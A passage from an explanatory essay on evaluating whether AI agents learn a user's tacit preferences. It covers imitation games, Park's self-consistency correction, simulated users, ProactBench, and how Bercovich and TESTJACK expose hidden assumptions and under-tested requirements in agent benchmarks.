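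In Collins's *Imitation Game*, a judge who belongs to a group questions two hidden people, one a fellow member and the other an outsider pretending to be one. The *pass rate* is the share of games in which the judge fails to identify the pretender. A perfect imitation should have a pass rate of about 50%, because a judge who has to choose and can't tell the two apart will be wrong about half the time.

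*Experiments with interactional expertise* reports that judges could not tell a group's members from people who had learned its language thoroughly without doing what members do, but could pick out people who had not learned it. Collins, who had spent decades talking to gravitational-wave physicists, took a similar test in their field. In 2006 *Nature* reported that nine of them had compared his answers to technical questions with those of a real physicist. Seven couldn't tell which was which, and the other two chose Collins as the physicist. The result shows that passing is possible, but nine judges and one set of questions are too few to measure how often it happens.

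Mara's bookkeeper could play the judge and ask Mara and the agent what they would do about various suppliers and customers. Their answers would have to be short and in the same format, or the bookkeeper might recognize the agent by its prose. The pass rate would be easier to interpret if the bookkeeper also questioned the friend who runs another shop and a copy of the agent that lacks Mara's records. If either fooled the bookkeeper as often as the agent did, the questions were too easy.

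However, the game only tests what a player can say, and Collins never claimed he could build a detector. An agent that can talk like Mara may still pay Harlow late, just as some agents could state a user's allergy but forgot it when asked for a recipe. So the bookkeeper should see some of the agent's work as well as its answers.

In software, people with the tacit knowledge judge proposed changes as part of their job. A project's maintainers decide whether to *merge* each change, or accept it into the program. Spangher and colleagues' data include these decisions for about 45,000 changes on GitHub. Among the best predictors of the decisions were whether the message with the change said what it did and why, and whether the change had a single purpose, neither of which tests of the code would reveal. A maintainer would probably also have noticed that the agent in *PRAXIS* had broken two unwritten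 conventions.

But maintainers may turn down a good change because nobody has time to look after it, and knowing who sent it may affect their decision. Approval is also different from correctness. On a question-and-answer site for math, Spangher and colleagues' programs for checking correctness hardly predicted which answers people accepted, scoring at most 0.55. Criteria such as a brief, clear argument did better, at about 0.65. The programs may have been bad at checking proofs, but people who ask a question often can't tell whether a clear answer is right.

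### When the user gives two different answers

The person who holds the knowledge may not give the same verdict twice. If Mara accepts a draft on Monday and rejects it two weeks later, no agent can agree with both decisions.

Researchers who build simulations of real people correct for this. In 2024, a group led by Joon Sung Park at Stanford had an AI interview 1,052 people for about two hours each, and gave each transcript to a language model that then answered survey questions as that person. The people answered the same questions themselves, and did so again two weeks later. The model matched their first answers about 69% of the time, while the people matched their own first answers about 81% of the time. Park's group divided one figure by the other:

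0.69 / 0.81 ≈ 0.85

The model therefore reproduced people's answers 85% as well as they did themselves. A model given only facts such as a person's age, sex and politics scored 71%, which is a fairer baseline than zero. The interviews added 14 points to that baseline.

The correction has a catch, because 100% is not the highest possible score. Suppose that Mara answers a set of yes-or-no questions, and on each one she gives her usual answer 90% of the time and the other answer when she is tired or distracted. Her answers on two occasions will agree when both are usual or both are unusual:

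0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

An agent that always gave her usual answer would match her 90% of the time and score 0.90 / 0.82, or about 110%. An agent that scored exactly 100% would therefore still get some of her settled preferences wrong.

An average can also hide where Mara is consistent. She might change her mind about the wording of half her reminders but never about when to pay Harlow. If the agent matches her on the reminders as often as she matches herself but pays Harlow late, its average will still look excellent. She should look separately at the questions she answered the same way both times, since a mistake on one of these is hard to blame on her inconsistency.

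When her answers differ, she should say why before anyone treats the difference as noise. She may have been careless, or she may have heard in the meantime that the customer's wife is ill. If she had heard that news, both answers were right when she gave them, and the answer key should record the date of each.

### Users who exist only in the test

Simulated users avoid this problem because they can answer from a fixed list. They are also cheap, and the same one can be used to test a hundred agents. But someone has already put everything a simulated user can draw on into words, in its instructions. If an agent asks a simulated Mara why she pays Harlow early, she will give the reason at once, whereas the real Mara might say, "I just like to get it done," and remember the reason that evening.

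Real people have been harder to interpret than simulated users where researchers have compared them. Brown and colleagues' driving tests were less accurate when real people supplied the preferences, and the users in Chen and colleagues' sample of real conversations rarely gave the clear replies that the test scenarios rely on. An agent's score with simulated users probably overstates how well it would learn from real ones.

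*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated users to test whether assistants notice needs that a user only implies. In one conversation, a user has finished preparing for an event and mentions loading the hatchback the next day. The assistant passes if it suggests packing the car in reverse order, so that the things needed first come out first, and fails if it only wishes the user a safe drive. GPT-5.4 planned the conversations and wrote the standard for each reply before the assistant answered, so it couldn't adjust the standard to suit the answer. It also scored the replies, although another model repeated the scoring as a check.

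This user is simulated, so nobody can ask them whether the packing tip was welcome. Harfi and colleagues instead asked people to compare two replies from the same model, one written with the standard in view and one without. People preferred the first in 80% of the 144 comparisons in which they had a preference. This is good evidence that people generally like such replies, but it doesn't show that the simulated users behave like real ones or that a particular user would want the tip. As in *Implicit Intelligence*, an assistant could do well just by being thoughtful toward everyone.

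Park's group suggests a better check, which is to compare the simulation with the person it represents. Before using a simulated Mara to test the agent, somebody should ask the simulation and the real Mara the same thirty questions, including a few about suppliers that her instructions don't mention. If the simulation chooses the discount when the real Mara wouldn't, an agent will score well for making the same mistake.

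### The test author's own assumptions

People who write tests also fill gaps without noticing. Bercovich (2026) describes the problem in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, drawing on more than a year of writing and reviewing tasks for Terminal Bench, a test of agents that work through typed commands. Because task writers know the answer, they may write a reference solution that goes straight to it. In one of Bercovich's examples, an agent has to process invoices that contain typing errors. The task writer's solution matches misspelled words by counting how many letters differ, which works on the errors the writer thought of but would have failed on other, equally realistic ones.

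Bercovich advises checking that the reference solution investigates before it acts, as an agent would have to. If it fixes a fault without first running any command that could reveal the fault, it relies on knowledge that the agent doesn't have. The scoring can contain hidden assumptions too. One task required the agent to set up a computer so that only certain people could perform certain operations. Some of its tests tried those operations, which is fair. Others compared the agent's exact settings with the author's, and could have failed an agent that reached the same result in another way.

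Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, offer a way to tell an agent's mistakes from an author's assumptions. They compare three sets of behavior: what the tests check (*T*), what the instructions require (*P*), and what the reference solution does (*G*). In a sound task each set lies inside the next:

*T* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *G*

Behavior in *P* but outside *T* is required and untested, so an agent can get it wrong and still pass. If a behavior is in *G* but outside *P*, it is just how the author happened to do it, and an agent can do something else without making a mistake.

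Their system, TestJack, looks for mistakes that the official tests don't check for. One model reads the instructions, writes a new test for something they require, and keeps it only if the reference solution passes and the agent's solution fails. Another model then decides from the instructions alone whether the test is fair. In October 2026, Yao and colleagues reported results for 4,487 solutions that had passed the official tests in five coding benchmarks. TestJack found a violated requirement in 1,545 of them, or 34.4%. Counting these solutions as failures lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

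One of these solutions was supposed to let a program overwrite part of a list in reverse order. It worked when the new values came from another list, the only case the official tests covered, but scrambled them when they came from the same list. In another task, the reference solution could save to a file with a colon in its name, but many agents' solutions couldn't. The instructions didn't make clear whether this was required, so Yao and colleagues blame the instructions, not the agents.

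A difference from the reference solution is weak evidence of a mistake. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier tool that looked for such differences. Its developers could confirm a mistake in only 28.6% of the differing solutions they reviewed.

TestJack discards every test that the reference solution fails, so it cannot reveal that the reference solution is wrong. If an author mistakenly believed that Mara wants the discount and wrote the reference solution accordingly, TestJack would discard any test that required the agent to pay Harlow early without a discount.

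Someone other than the author has to catch that kind of error. If Mara writes the key for her own test, she should give her bookkeeper the records and the questions, without the answers, before she scores the agent. Suppose the bookkeeper reads every past payment and concludes that Harlow can wait until day thirty when there is no discount. Then the right date is an ask-only detail, and the key should credit the agent for asking Mara about it.
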